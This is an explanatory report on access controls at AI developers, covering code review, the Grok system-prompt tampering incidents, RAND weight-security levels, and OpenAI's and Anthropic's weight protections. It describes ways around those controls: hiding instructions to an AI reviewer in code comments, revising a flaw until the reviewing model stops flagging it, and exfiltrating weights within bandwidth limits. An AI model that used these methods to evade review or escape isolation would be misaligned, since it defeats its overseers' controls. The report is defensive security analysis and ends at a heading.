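Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is an open standard for protecting software against tampering on its way from author to user. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November of that year, introduced a "Source Track" that deals with how people write, review and manage code. SLSA's *Source* defines four levels:

- At Level 1, the organization keeps its code in a version control system, which stores each version separately.
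- At Level 2, the platform preserves the full history of a branch and issues tamper-resistant records of who changed it, when, and which controls applied.
- At Level 3, the platform continuously enforces the organization's own rules on the branches it has chosen to protect.
- At Level 4, two trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch.

A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. Level 4 requires either that the author and reviewer be two different trusted persons, or that two trusted reviewers approve a change from someone else. An untrusted person may read the code, propose changes and review them, but may not approve them. A company can therefore reach Level 4 while letting its whole staff read the training repository.

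The detailed rules require approval to cover the final version of a change, so the three lines the engineer added on Wednesday need their own review. If a colleague approves her code for an experimental branch, she needs a new approval to move it to the main one, except in well-understood automatic merges. The platform has to show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do. It must also prevent people from rewriting a branch's history, so that no one can remove the evidence afterwards.

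SLSA uses a concept called continuity to address administrators who switch a rule off. An organization can claim a control only from the first version that the control protected. If somebody adds a version while the control is off, the organization can no longer claim continuous protection for the branch and has to start the claim again from a later version. This doesn't prevent the unreviewed merge. Continuity also doesn't cover older code, so a backdoor that somebody planted before the company adopted the rule would remain.

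Organizations may give a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates outside software libraries, a standing exception that lets it merge changes without two approvals. SLSA limits this exception to software whose identity and code no single person can influence. An intruder who gains control of the robot's account can still use the exception to bypass the two-approval rule.

The standard requires the platform to display changes to plain text in readable form, but only recommends doing so for other files. This matters for AI developers because no reviewer could tell by reading a checkpoint's billions of numbers whether somebody had altered a few. Review can protect the training code and configuration, but a developer has to rely on digital fingerprints and tight limits on write access to protect the weights.

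Meeting SLSA's review requirement also doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code. SLSA recommends that reviews cover at least the code's security-relevant properties, but two colleagues who approve each other's work after a glance still meet the requirement.

### Carrying the rule through to the machines

Google built a system called Binary Authorization for Borg that enforces code review when a program starts. Borg starts and manages programs across Google's data centers. Google (2019) presented the check as a way to reduce the risk from insiders. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, which describes the system as of May 2024, follows a change through four steps.

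At Google, at least one engineer other than the author reviews and approves a code change, and the owners of the affected system must agree. This applies to most of Google's source code, which sits in one central repository. An isolated build system then turns the code into a program and issues a signed certificate listing the sources and settings that went into it. Any later alteration to the program invalidates the signature. The build system packages the program for Borg, which runs it under a service identity. This identity works like a service account and determines what data the program can reach.

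The authorization check comes between the last two steps. Every service has a policy stating what code may run under its identity. When somebody submits a program, Borg's central controller checks it against that policy before issuing the credentials the program needs to contact other services. If the program fails, Borg doesn't start it, even if the person who submitted it has permission to deploy. The default policy has three requirements:

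- Google can trace the program back to readable source code, which it keeps for at least 18 months.
- The code comes from a specified place in the central repository, which generally means that somebody has reviewed it.
- The settings supplied at deployment have gone through the same review as the code.

The third requirement matters because a reviewed program can behave differently if an engineer can start it with an unreviewed option, such as one that sends the program's output to another address. Changes to the policy also need review, so an engineer can't relax it alone and then deploy whatever she likes.

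Like SLSA, the system allows exceptions. During an outage, a developer can override the check and run unreviewed code after giving a written justification. The system then logs the event with a copy of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. A separate process checks running programs at least once a day and reports those that don't meet the current policy. These measures make misuse of the override easy to discover. That may be enough if someone has tampered with a program, since Google can restore the earlier version. It helps less if the unreviewed program has already copied a secret file and sent it elsewhere.

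Services without access to sensitive data may run under looser policies or, in some cases, with the check turned off. Google also exempts work that doesn't suit human review before deployment, and its first example is the iterative development of machine learning code. It says that other controls compensate but doesn't describe them, so an AI developer copying the system would find little guidance on the code it most needs to protect.

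### Two changes to Grok's instructions

Settings can matter as much as code. Review didn't reliably cover them at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had two incidents involving the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok.

In February 2025, about a week after xAI released Grok 3, users found a new line in its prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." VentureBeat reported that a user known as Wyatt Walls had posted screenshots. According to Nolan (2025), *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results saying*, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk wasn't involved, and that the company reversed the change as soon as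 people pointed it out.

A former xAI engineer, Benjamin De Kraker, asked publicly whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review. According to Babuschkin, at least one person could, but he said the system was working as it should because users could see the prompt and had reported the problem. That amounts to having the public review a change after it has taken effect.

Three months later, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users who had asked about something else. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that this went on for several hours. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that an unauthorized change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This time, the company said its "existing code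 review process for prompt changes was circumvented." Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had reversed the change.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and invite comments on every change, to add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review, and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team. It kept the first promise quickly, and Newsday quoted an instruction from the published text: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The promised review checks matter most for access control and are the hardest to check from outside. VentureBeat noted that xAI hadn't said exactly what changed or how the change got past the approval process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that the company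 hadn't said what happened to the staff involved.

"Circumvented" could describe several failures. An administrator may have used a right to skip the review, and the remedy would be to remove that right. The product may have loaded its prompt from a database that people could edit directly, so the reviewed copy in the repository had no effect. The remedy would then be to make the product refuse any prompt that didn't come from the protected branch, as Google's rule on deployment settings does for its own services. Or a colleague may have approved the change without reading it, and the remedy would be to choose reviewers more carefully.

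Publishing the prompt helps outsiders notice a change only if the published file is the one the product uses, which they can't directly confirm. Publication also doesn't prevent changes that the company wants. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had altered the system prompt again and that users were complaining of a shift to the right. On July 8, according to PolitiFact, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. If the July change was a company decision, a rule requiring two approvals would not have stopped it. Such a rule makes the prompt more likely to reflect what the organization intends, whether or not that intention is good.

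### How often reviewers notice a flaw

A second person's approval is a stronger safeguard if that person would notice something wrong. Two University of Zurich experiments tested whether reviewers notice ordinary security flaws.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 146 participants recruited online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations, without knowing the study was about security. For 80 participants, the code contained a textbook flaw called SQL injection, in which a program pastes a user's input straight into a database command, so the user can type in a command of their own. The other 66 received code that failed to check a number, so entering a negative amount gave the user an unintended benefit.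 Both flaws stem from a failure to check input, and their remedies are similar.

Of the 80 participants whose code contained the SQL injection, 52 (65 percent) found it, but only 14 of the 66 (21 percent) whose code contained the unchecked number found that flaw. The researchers then told those who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and 20 more found it on a second look. The remaining 60, or 41 percent of all participants, never did, and 45 of them had the less familiar flaw. Reviewers seem to have found flaws more often by recognizing a familiar pattern than by working out from the code what an attacker could do.

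A second experiment tested how much the reviewer's instructions matter. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants a 160-line change that handled user registration for a web service. The change had two security flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers have long known how to break. One group received no special instructions, a second was told that the researchers were interested in security, and two more groups also received a security checklist.

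| | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions (33 people) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to look for security problems (41 people) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |

The checklists brought no significant further improvement, even when cut to seven questions relevant to the change. The one person in the first group who noticed the password worked at a bank that warned its staff about this mistake. Others said they had been looking at the code's structure or had assumed that somebody else would assess its security.

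A company could improve its reviews with little effort by telling reviewers what to look for. Even with that instruction, about half of the participants missed the password. If each reviewer had a 46 percent chance of noticing it and they worked independently, the company would need four reviewers for a 90 percent chance that at least one did. At 21 percent, it would need ten. These estimates are probably too low, because many participants missed the flaws for the same reason, which suggests that reviewers' mistakes aren't independent.

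Both studies used volunteers who were reading unfamiliar code with nothing at stake. Colleagues who know a system well might do better, but they might also do worse when they are tired, have many other changes to review, or have trusted the author for years. The detection rates are best read as a warning that one competent reviewer can approve a change and still miss a lot.

### Mistakes and deliberate harm

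The flaws in these experiments were the kind programmers introduce by accident, and nobody had tried to hide them. A dishonest engineer can choose a flaw that few people recognize, split it between several pull requests that each look harmless, and send them to the colleague who reads least carefully. Detection rates for deliberate sabotage could therefore be lower than those Braz and colleagues measured, although neither experiment tested this.

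Review can still discourage an engineer who plans a harmful change, because she has to show it to a colleague and the platform records it under her name. An earlier version of SLSA's source requirements listed deterrence as a benefit of attributing each change to a particular person. If her plan takes five separate changes and a reviewer has a 21 percent chance of noticing each, the chance that all five get through is 0.79^5, or about 31 percent, which may be too low for someone risking her career or prosecution.

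The deterrent is weaker if the flaw looks like an honest mistake. If a colleague finds a missing check, the engineer can apologize and fix it, and most of the time the mistake was honest. Suspicion would arise only if somebody noticed that the same engineer kept making the same convenient mistake, which requires reviewing her changes together instead of one by one.

Attribution also does little to deter an outsider who has stolen an account, because the record shows the employee's name. Review helps mainly by putting the intruder's change in front of a colleague, who may ask why the employee is suddenly editing the data filter, or mention the change to her at lunch. But an intruder who controls two accounts can use one to approve changes made from the other, and the platform will record a proper review. Requiring a hardware key for each approval makes this harder.

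### When AI writes most of the code

According to Anthropic's own figures in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. If AI lets an engineer produce twice as many changes, somebody has to review twice as many, and reviewers don't automatically become faster.

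*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one unnamed company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells software to other businesses and gave its developers AI coding tools without a spending limit. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

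| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row shows that output per developer grew 2.09 times. Because more developers were also active, total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to handle. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and roughly doubled the number approved without comment. Multiplying the shares by the average developer's output shows that pull requests with a human comment rose only from about 8 to 9 a month, while those that no human reviewed rose from about 2 to 14.

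The researchers found no sudden drop in quality. They described the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell by six points, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers were still paying attention to AI-authored pull requests, since these took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge and drew somewhat more comments than other changes of similar size by the same author.

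These results are reassuring about ordinary mistakes that somebody notices within days, but they are weak evidence about tampering. A company reverses a change when someone finds a fault in it, and nobody complains about a concealed backdoor until somebody uses it. He and colleagues note that their measures miss defects, incidents and long-term maintenance problems, and that the changes labeled as AI-written may be safer than AI-written changes in general. They studied a single company, which isn't an AI developer, and couldn't assign the tools at random.

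The fall from 89 to 68 percent is the most important result for access control. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. For those pull requests, one person can again change the code without another person's agreement, unless the AI reviewer counts as the second party.

AI agents with their own accounts create a similar gap. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to write a change, the agent submits it under its service account, and she approves it. The platform may accept the review because two accounts were involved, but only one person has agreed to the change. SLSA's Level 4 doesn't allow this. It counts only humans as trusted persons, so a second engineer would also have to approve. A company might try to classify the agent as a trusted robot instead. The agent could meet the wording of that definition if no single engineer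 can alter its code, even though one engineer's instructions determine what it writes.

### Can AI review AI?

AI reviewers can examine every change, including the fourteen a month that would otherwise get no review, and they don't get tired. A company can also instruct them to look for security flaws every time. Braz and colleagues found that this instruction alone made a large difference among human reviewers, but people forget it. An AI reviewer also doesn't owe the author any favors, and a company could assign one a narrow task, such as checking whether a change affects who can read the weights.

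The main objection is that an AI author and an AI reviewer may share blind spots. If both are copies of the same model or learned from similar data, the reviewer may accept flawed code for the same reasons the author wrote it. Two reviewers who each miss half of all flaws would together miss a quarter if their errors were independent, but still half if they always missed the same ones.

Evidence from scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers are more alike than human ones. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two humans and 5.1 percent for a human and an AI. Three AI reviewers together examined 83.0 percent of the parts that a human panel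 did, but made only 46.3 percent of the panel's specific criticisms.

The comparison with code review needs care, because the study covered reviews of papers and did not measure what all the reviewers missed. It also compared reviewers with each other and did not test whether a model overlooks its own mistakes. Still, it suggests that a second AI reviewer adds fewer new points than a person would. It also supports using AI alongside people, because 81.8 percent of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate the automated reviewers that are replacing humans in code review.

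An engineer who intends harm can also exploit a model that reviews code. She can hide instructions to the model in a code comment. She can also submit a flawed change privately to the same model and revise it until the model no longer flags it, then send it for review, which is much riskier to try with a colleague. If the same model writes and reviews the code, tampering with its weights will compromise both the code and the review. Using another company's model as the reviewer would reduce this last risk, but would mean showing that company the training code.

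An AI reviewer has its own settings, including a system prompt. An engineer who can edit that prompt can tell the reviewer to ignore a folder, so the developer needs to protect the prompt at least as well as the code the reviewer checks.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go ahead without human approval and to monitor which code humans no longer review. An AI developer should always require a second person to review changes to files such as system prompts, data filters, safety tests, the list of code owners and the AI reviewer's instructions. These files are probably a small part of the code, so a team with limited time could still read every change to them. The developer could then ask the reviewers to look specifically for harm.

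## How is access to model weights restricted further?

Code review doesn't stop someone from reading a file and stealing its contents, so developers protect weights in other ways. Weights are easier to protect than code in some respects. A large model's weights sit in a few enormous files, whereas an important idea from the training code may fit in an email. Most staff also need to use the model but don't need to copy its weights.

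*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws a similar contrast between a model's weights and its architecture. An engineer can memorize the architecture, and many more people need to know it, including those who make the model run more efficiently.

Developers can't keep a model's weights offline while it is in use, because the machines that run it need the weights and are connected to a network. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reported OpenAI's argument that a model has to be accessible online to be useful, both for services such as ChatGPT and for research.

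### RAND's five security levels

RAND lists 38 "attack vectors," or ways of getting at the weights, in nine groups. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies, and searched for real cases of each attack. Hardware keys and short membership lists help against some vectors, such as stolen passwords. Other vectors include bribery, an armed break-in and a forgotten copy on a less secure server. RAND also mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

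Extra spending on one group of controls doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, a developer with a perfect list of who has access can still have its weights stolen from a copy it forgot about.

The experts rated how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level and attackers | Copies | People | Approvals | Interfaces |
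|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1: amateurs | Mainly in cloud data centers | Relevant groups of staff | None, but a log records each access | No special requirement |
| SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts | On servers only, never on laptops | Relevant staff, up to the whole development team | None from a second person, but a hardware key for sensitive actions | Internal network or secure remote connection |
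| SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders | In a few centrally managed places | 100 with output-limited access, 50 with direct access on an isolated network, 20 able to make copies | Several people, including a senior executive, for each authorized copying; two people for changes to sensitive code | One of several restricted types, described below |
| SL4: most operations by leading state groups | Only in setups physically separate from other systems | No new headcount, but no one or two people can reach the machines without further approval | At least 24 hours for colleagues to examine changes to the interface code | Special-purpose hardware that can't run arbitrary code |
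| SL5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | On a completely isolated network or in tamperproof hardware | Nobody works with the system alone | Several people for any data leaving the isolated network | In the tamperproof hardware, only running and fine-tuning the model |

The largest change for staff comes between SL2 and SL3. At SL2, researchers may make copies that nobody tracks individually, if each copy meets the security rules, and the whole development team may have access. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, but SL2 isn't meant to stop them. At SL3, staff can't make extra copies, and nobody has permanent access.

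The limits of 100, 50 and 20 people came from consulting experts, who disagreed about them. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND offers the security levels as a rough guide to how much protection a set of measures gives, and says they are not a complete standard. It considered SL5 unachievable in 2024.

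RAND later published a catalogue of security controls, including 19 for model weights. It repeats much of the earlier advice, such as role-based access, encryption and isolated storage, but doesn't specify how many people may have access or how many approvals are needed. Its main addition is protection against tampering, which the 2024 report largely left out. The catalogue recommends that developers regularly verify the weights using digital fingerprints and signatures, and keep a central inventory of the models they have in use. It also recommends regular backups, which protect against deletion but create more copies to guard. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examined algorithmic insights, which are harder to confine than weights.

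### What a second approval is worth

Suppose 100 people can read the weights, and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of stealing them in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent. Cutting access to 20 people lowers that chance to 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2.0 percent.

Under two-party authorization, a thief needs a dishonest approver. If each of 100 people with access independently has a 0.001 chance of being dishonest, the chance that both members of a given pair are dishonest is 0.001², or one in a million. The 100 people form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs, so the expected number of dishonest pairs is about 0.005. On these assumptions, requiring an approver for all 100 people reduces the risk more than removing 80 of them from the access list, which would leave an expected 0.02 dishonest people. Requiring an approver also takes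 less research time if approvers respond quickly.

The 0.1 percent figure is invented, but the comparison depends more on two other assumptions. One is that an honest approver always refuses a dishonest request. In practice, such a request will usually look ordinary, because the engineer needs the weights for her job. Her colleague can confirm that she works on the project but can't tell what she will do with the files. If honest colleagues approve half of all dishonest requests, the yearly chance of a theft rises to about 4.9 percent. If they approve nine in ten, it is 8.6 percent, almost as high as with no approver.

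Short grants can make careless approvals more likely. If 100 people have to renew their access every working day, they make 500 requests a week. Five approvers would then handle 20 each per day, and most would soon stop asking questions. A developer can reduce the number of requests by letting people do routine work without access to the weight files, so that approvers have time to discuss the requests that remain.

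The other assumption is that the two people's failures are unrelated. An outsider who takes over the system that manages staff laptops may gain control of both the requester's and the approver's accounts. If the chance of that is 1 percent a year, it is about twice as likely as the dishonest pair. Hardware keys help against this kind of takeover, as they do in code review. They help less against a recruiter who has won over one employee and asks her which of her friends might feel the same way.

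### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company protects the supercomputers it uses to develop its models. Staff sign in through Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, which can apply extra checks to risky sessions and flag unusual logins. Kubernetes, which starts and manages programs across many machines, applies role-based permissions to research jobs and limits their privileges and network connections.

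OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to manage access to sensitive resources. An engineer searches for the resource she needs, and a language model (GPT-4 at the time) suggests roles that would give her access. Her request then goes to the approvers named in the policy for that resource. The policy can be loose for ordinary resources, but storage that holds model weights requires approval from more than one party. The grant expires after a set period unless she renews it, which makes it a form of just-in-time access.

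An engineer who doesn't know which of several hundred roles opens a folder will often ask for a broad one that is sure to work. OpenAI wanted the language model to steer people toward narrower roles, and relied on the requester and, where the policy required it, the approvers to catch bad suggestions. Overly narrow suggestions are probably easier to catch than overly broad ones, because an engineer will complain if she can't open the folder but has no reason to report a role that works. The approver therefore needs to see what else the role would open.

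OpenAI surrounded these approvals with other controls:

- The storage for research weights connects to the company's systems through private links, which reduces its exposure to the internet.
- Programs in the research environment can send data only to internet destinations on an approved list.
- Merging code into the branch from which OpenAI deploys its infrastructure requires approval from more than one party. Automated checks enforce the expected configuration with every change, usually several times a day.
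- Only certain staff can create or start the automated jobs that build the infrastructure, because those jobs can reach stored passwords and keys.

The third of these makes it harder for an administrator to loosen a setting and leave it that way. OpenAI also allowed exceptions where research needed them, with other controls to compensate. It didn't say how many people had to approve a request, how long a grant lasted, or whether an approved researcher could copy the files to another machine, which RAND's SL3 doesn't allow. The approvals in OpenAI's design clearly go beyond SL2, but without those details outsiders can't tell whether the design reached SL3.

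Later statements show parts of the design changing. In 2024 the system ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A later recruitment page, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, describes a team that protects weights "across multiple cloud environments." Each cloud has its own permission system, so the team has to keep several sets of rules consistent. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* says the company also works with partners on hardware-backed security and "zero-trust" architectures, which check each request instead of trusting everything inside the company network.

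The isolation rules of August 2026 went further than the 2024 design, which had added an extra layer of isolation for some higher-risk tasks. OpenAI applied the new rules even to software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output. It also began investing in automated tests in which its own models continuously attack the isolation boundaries. AccessManager does not cover a program that breaks out of its isolation, because it governs only people who request access.

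### Anthropic's ASL-3 measures

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. Anthropic had not established that the model needed these protections and adopted them as a precaution, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The security measures aim to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights."

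Anthropic added more than 100 controls. To access weights, an employee must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. The permission then expires. This process resembles AccessManager, except that Anthropic specifies the hardware key and the stated reason, both of which make it harder to use a stolen account without being noticed. The approver can also check the reason, and an investigator can later compare it with what the employee did.

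Anthropic also tightened controls on the systems around the weights. Company laptops run only approved programs. Some changes to the repositories that hold weights and security infrastructure need additional reviews. The most important files have designated owners, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically. Claude helps review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Partners that run Anthropic's models on their own systems must have equivalent controls, including role-based access and code review by more than one person.

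The company also uses decoys called honeypots. RAND's example is a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has permission to use, so anyone who opens the copy sets off an alarm. Many of the experts RAND consulted considered honeypots ineffective.

When Anthropic announced its controls, it listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks. Some ways around the controls therefore still existed, though the company didn't say how many or whether any led to the weights.

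Anthropic's position on insiders is more contentious. On May 14, 2025, it amended a footnote in its Responsible Scaling Policy to exclude both "sophisticated" and "state-compromised" insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 Security Standard must protect against. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders. The policy defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. It classes all other insiders as basic.

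These definitions depend only on access, not skill. A new researcher who can request one hour with the weights counts as sophisticated, while an expert hacker in another department counts as basic. The standard therefore does not cover the employees who are best placed to steal the weights. RAND defined SL3 as a level that can likely stop insiders, so it differs from Anthropic's ASL-3 despite the similar name.

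*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes these definitions and disputes that the company meets its own standard. In Anthropic's defense, the exclusion limits what the company claims but doesn't remove any controls. The new researcher still needs a colleague's approval, and no company can guarantee that it will stop every determined person whose job involves the weights. But the policy's main text lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers, so a reader who skipped the footnote would expect more protection than Anthropic had promised.

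The definitions above come from version 2.2 of the policy, under which Anthropic activated the measures. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect in February 2026, so these definitions don't necessarily describe Anthropic's current commitment.

### How long it takes to send a model

Anthropic caps how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold its model weights, a measure that relies on the weights' large size. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says that many of the company's controls follow established practice elsewhere, but that these "egress bandwidth controls" are more specific to protecting weights.

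If a model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes two bytes, the weights occupy 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending them over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 44 hours, so a thief who started on Friday evening would finish on Sunday afternoon. At 1 megabit a second, it would take 185 days.

A thief could steal less data, however, because RAND says models still perform decently with only four bits per parameter. That reduces the 2 terabytes to half a terabyte. The last row of the table uses RAND's example limit for a server on which researchers may run any code.

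| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (2 TB) | Four-bit copy (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | about 570 years | about 143 years |

Part of a model may also be worth stealing, so RAND advises developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than the files, and ideally even smaller.

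A limit of 1 megabit a second on outbound data only delays a thief, so the developer also has to notice the transfer before it finishes. The limit protects code much less well, because 100 megabytes of source code could be copied out in about 13 minutes at that speed.

The limit must also allow for legitimate traffic. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 30,000 tokens per second, which may be plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular chatbot. Moving the model to a new data center at that speed would take half a year, so the developer needs a faster route for authorized copies. A thief will look for that route, and RAND's extra approvals for copying protect it.

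RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on how much data can leave a company's systems. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard that would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would greatly disrupt that work. Anthropic's experience offers limited support for the first view. The company reported that introducing the limits forced it to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. But in May 2025 it still called the controls preliminary, and expected the limits to eventually become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. It added that it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

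### Researchers who need direct access

Some researchers need to do more than send the model questions. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and others fine-tune it, which means training a finished model further. RAND acknowledges that many existing methods, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, give full access to the weights and don't meet the requirements of SL3. Some of this research aims to find out whether a model is safe, so restricting access to the weights could leave the developer knowing less about the model's safety.

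According to RAND, researchers can do most of this work through restricted interfaces. For fine-tuning, it suggests letting a researcher send inputs into the model and receive the values from its final layer. She then sends back how those values should change, and the system works out the corresponding changes to the inputs. She never sees the weights in between. The developer has to design such functions carefully. If a function returns one weight per call, an engineer could extract the weights by calling it a trillion times. A function that lets her choose any formula for scoring the model's errors could also reveal the weights piece by piece.

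Interpretability researchers need the values that this interface hides. For them, RAND suggests a server that lets them run any code but limits how much data they can export. A researcher could search the whole model for signs of a particular behavior and export a chart of the results, but she would have trouble exporting the raw data. Recording 10,000 internal values for each of a million tokens, at two bytes per value, would produce 20 gigabytes. RAND proposes a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte per researcher, so exporting that data would take 20 months. She would therefore have to analyze it on the server, and the developer would have to provide her usual tools there.

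Under that allowance, one researcher would need 500 months, or almost 42 years, to remove a four-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model. But RAND suggests capping the number of such accounts at, for example, 50, and an intruder who controlled all 50 could take the same copy in ten months. The developer should therefore also limit the combined output of all accounts, as RAND recommends, for example to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year.

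For work that fits neither interface, researchers can use an isolated workspace. There they can read the weights and run any code on machines with no outside connections, in a room that no electronic device may enter or leave. They could still leave with what they remember or write on paper, but that would be a tiny fraction of a terabyte of weights. RAND expects isolated workspaces to cost more and to be hard to provide for many people. The device ban also becomes harder to enforce as electronics get smaller.

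Better hardware could make some of these restrictions easier to enforce. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, is valuable. In RAND's version, the key never leaves that part, which runs only code that auditors have checked in advance and releases only the model's answers. Even an administrator who copied the files couldn't use them. In mid-2024, the technology was not yet ready for everyday use on AI chips, and existing versions didn't protect against someone with physical access to the chip. Interpretability researchers would also still need the isolated room, because they want to write and run code freely, without advance checks.

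There is little evidence on how much of a burden these restrictions impose. RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates for the stricter levels. Anthropic said that its new rules for code changes did not significantly slow its engineers, but it published no measurements, and those rules affect code more than research on the weights. The delays that OpenAI reported in 2026 came from a much wider program, so they are weak evidence of the burden of restricting one researcher's access. A developer could learn more from its own approval records by counting the hours researchers wait for access to the weights and the number of their requests that a restricted interface could have served.

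## Why is training code harder to restrict than weights?

A developer can keep a model's weights on a few servers and let most staff use the model without copying the weights. Training code is harder to restrict because engineers have to read it to fix or extend it. They usually keep a copy of the repository on their laptops, and pieces of the code end up in chat messages, design documents and slides. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers to reduce the number of such copies, but doubt that anyone can isolate the know-how completely.

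The valuable part of the code can also be very small. Under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, copying a trillion-parameter model would take about 570 years. Copying a 200-character description of a new training method would take about two seconds, and an engineer could just remember it. Experts at a workshop held for the 2026 study said that even the transformer's attention mechanism, the idea behind most current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

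Some insights are too large for anyone to memorize, such as a complete training system, which may take tens of thousands of lines of code. Others are hard to hide however well a company guards its code, because outsiders can infer them from the finished product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Still others are worth stealing for only a few weeks, before competitors find them independently. A developer therefore has to decide which parts of its code deserve protection before it decides who may read them.

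### How an idea can leak

For their July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reviewed the literature, collected judgments from 20 experts through a workshop and worksheets, and interviewed eight experts in more depth. They list 44 attack vectors in nine categories: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing it, attacking AI-specific software, recruiting or manipulating people, reaching data or networks by unusual means, gaining physical access, and compromising suppliers. Thirty-eight of the vectors come from RAND's 2024 work on weights.

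The six additions are:

- former employees;
- elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in an apparently innocent conversation;
- surveillance from outside a building;
- surveillance from inside it;
- shoulder surfing, or reading a screen in passing;
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later copies out secrets.

All but the last of these attacks exploit what somebody knows, says or displays. Repository permissions help against them only by reducing the number of people who know anything sensitive. Such attacks can also take very little skill. In a 2016 Ponemon Institute experiment cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, testers at 46 companies tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking, and succeeded in 91 percent of attempts.

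AI coding assistants can also give engineers access to restricted code. Checking the user's permissions as well as the assistant's prevents it from showing an engineer files she can't open. But if the developer trained the assistant on restricted code, it may reveal what it learned without opening a file, so those checks won't stop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the risks before training on sensitive documents and keeping the resulting model inside the same security boundary as the documents.

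### The five insight security levels

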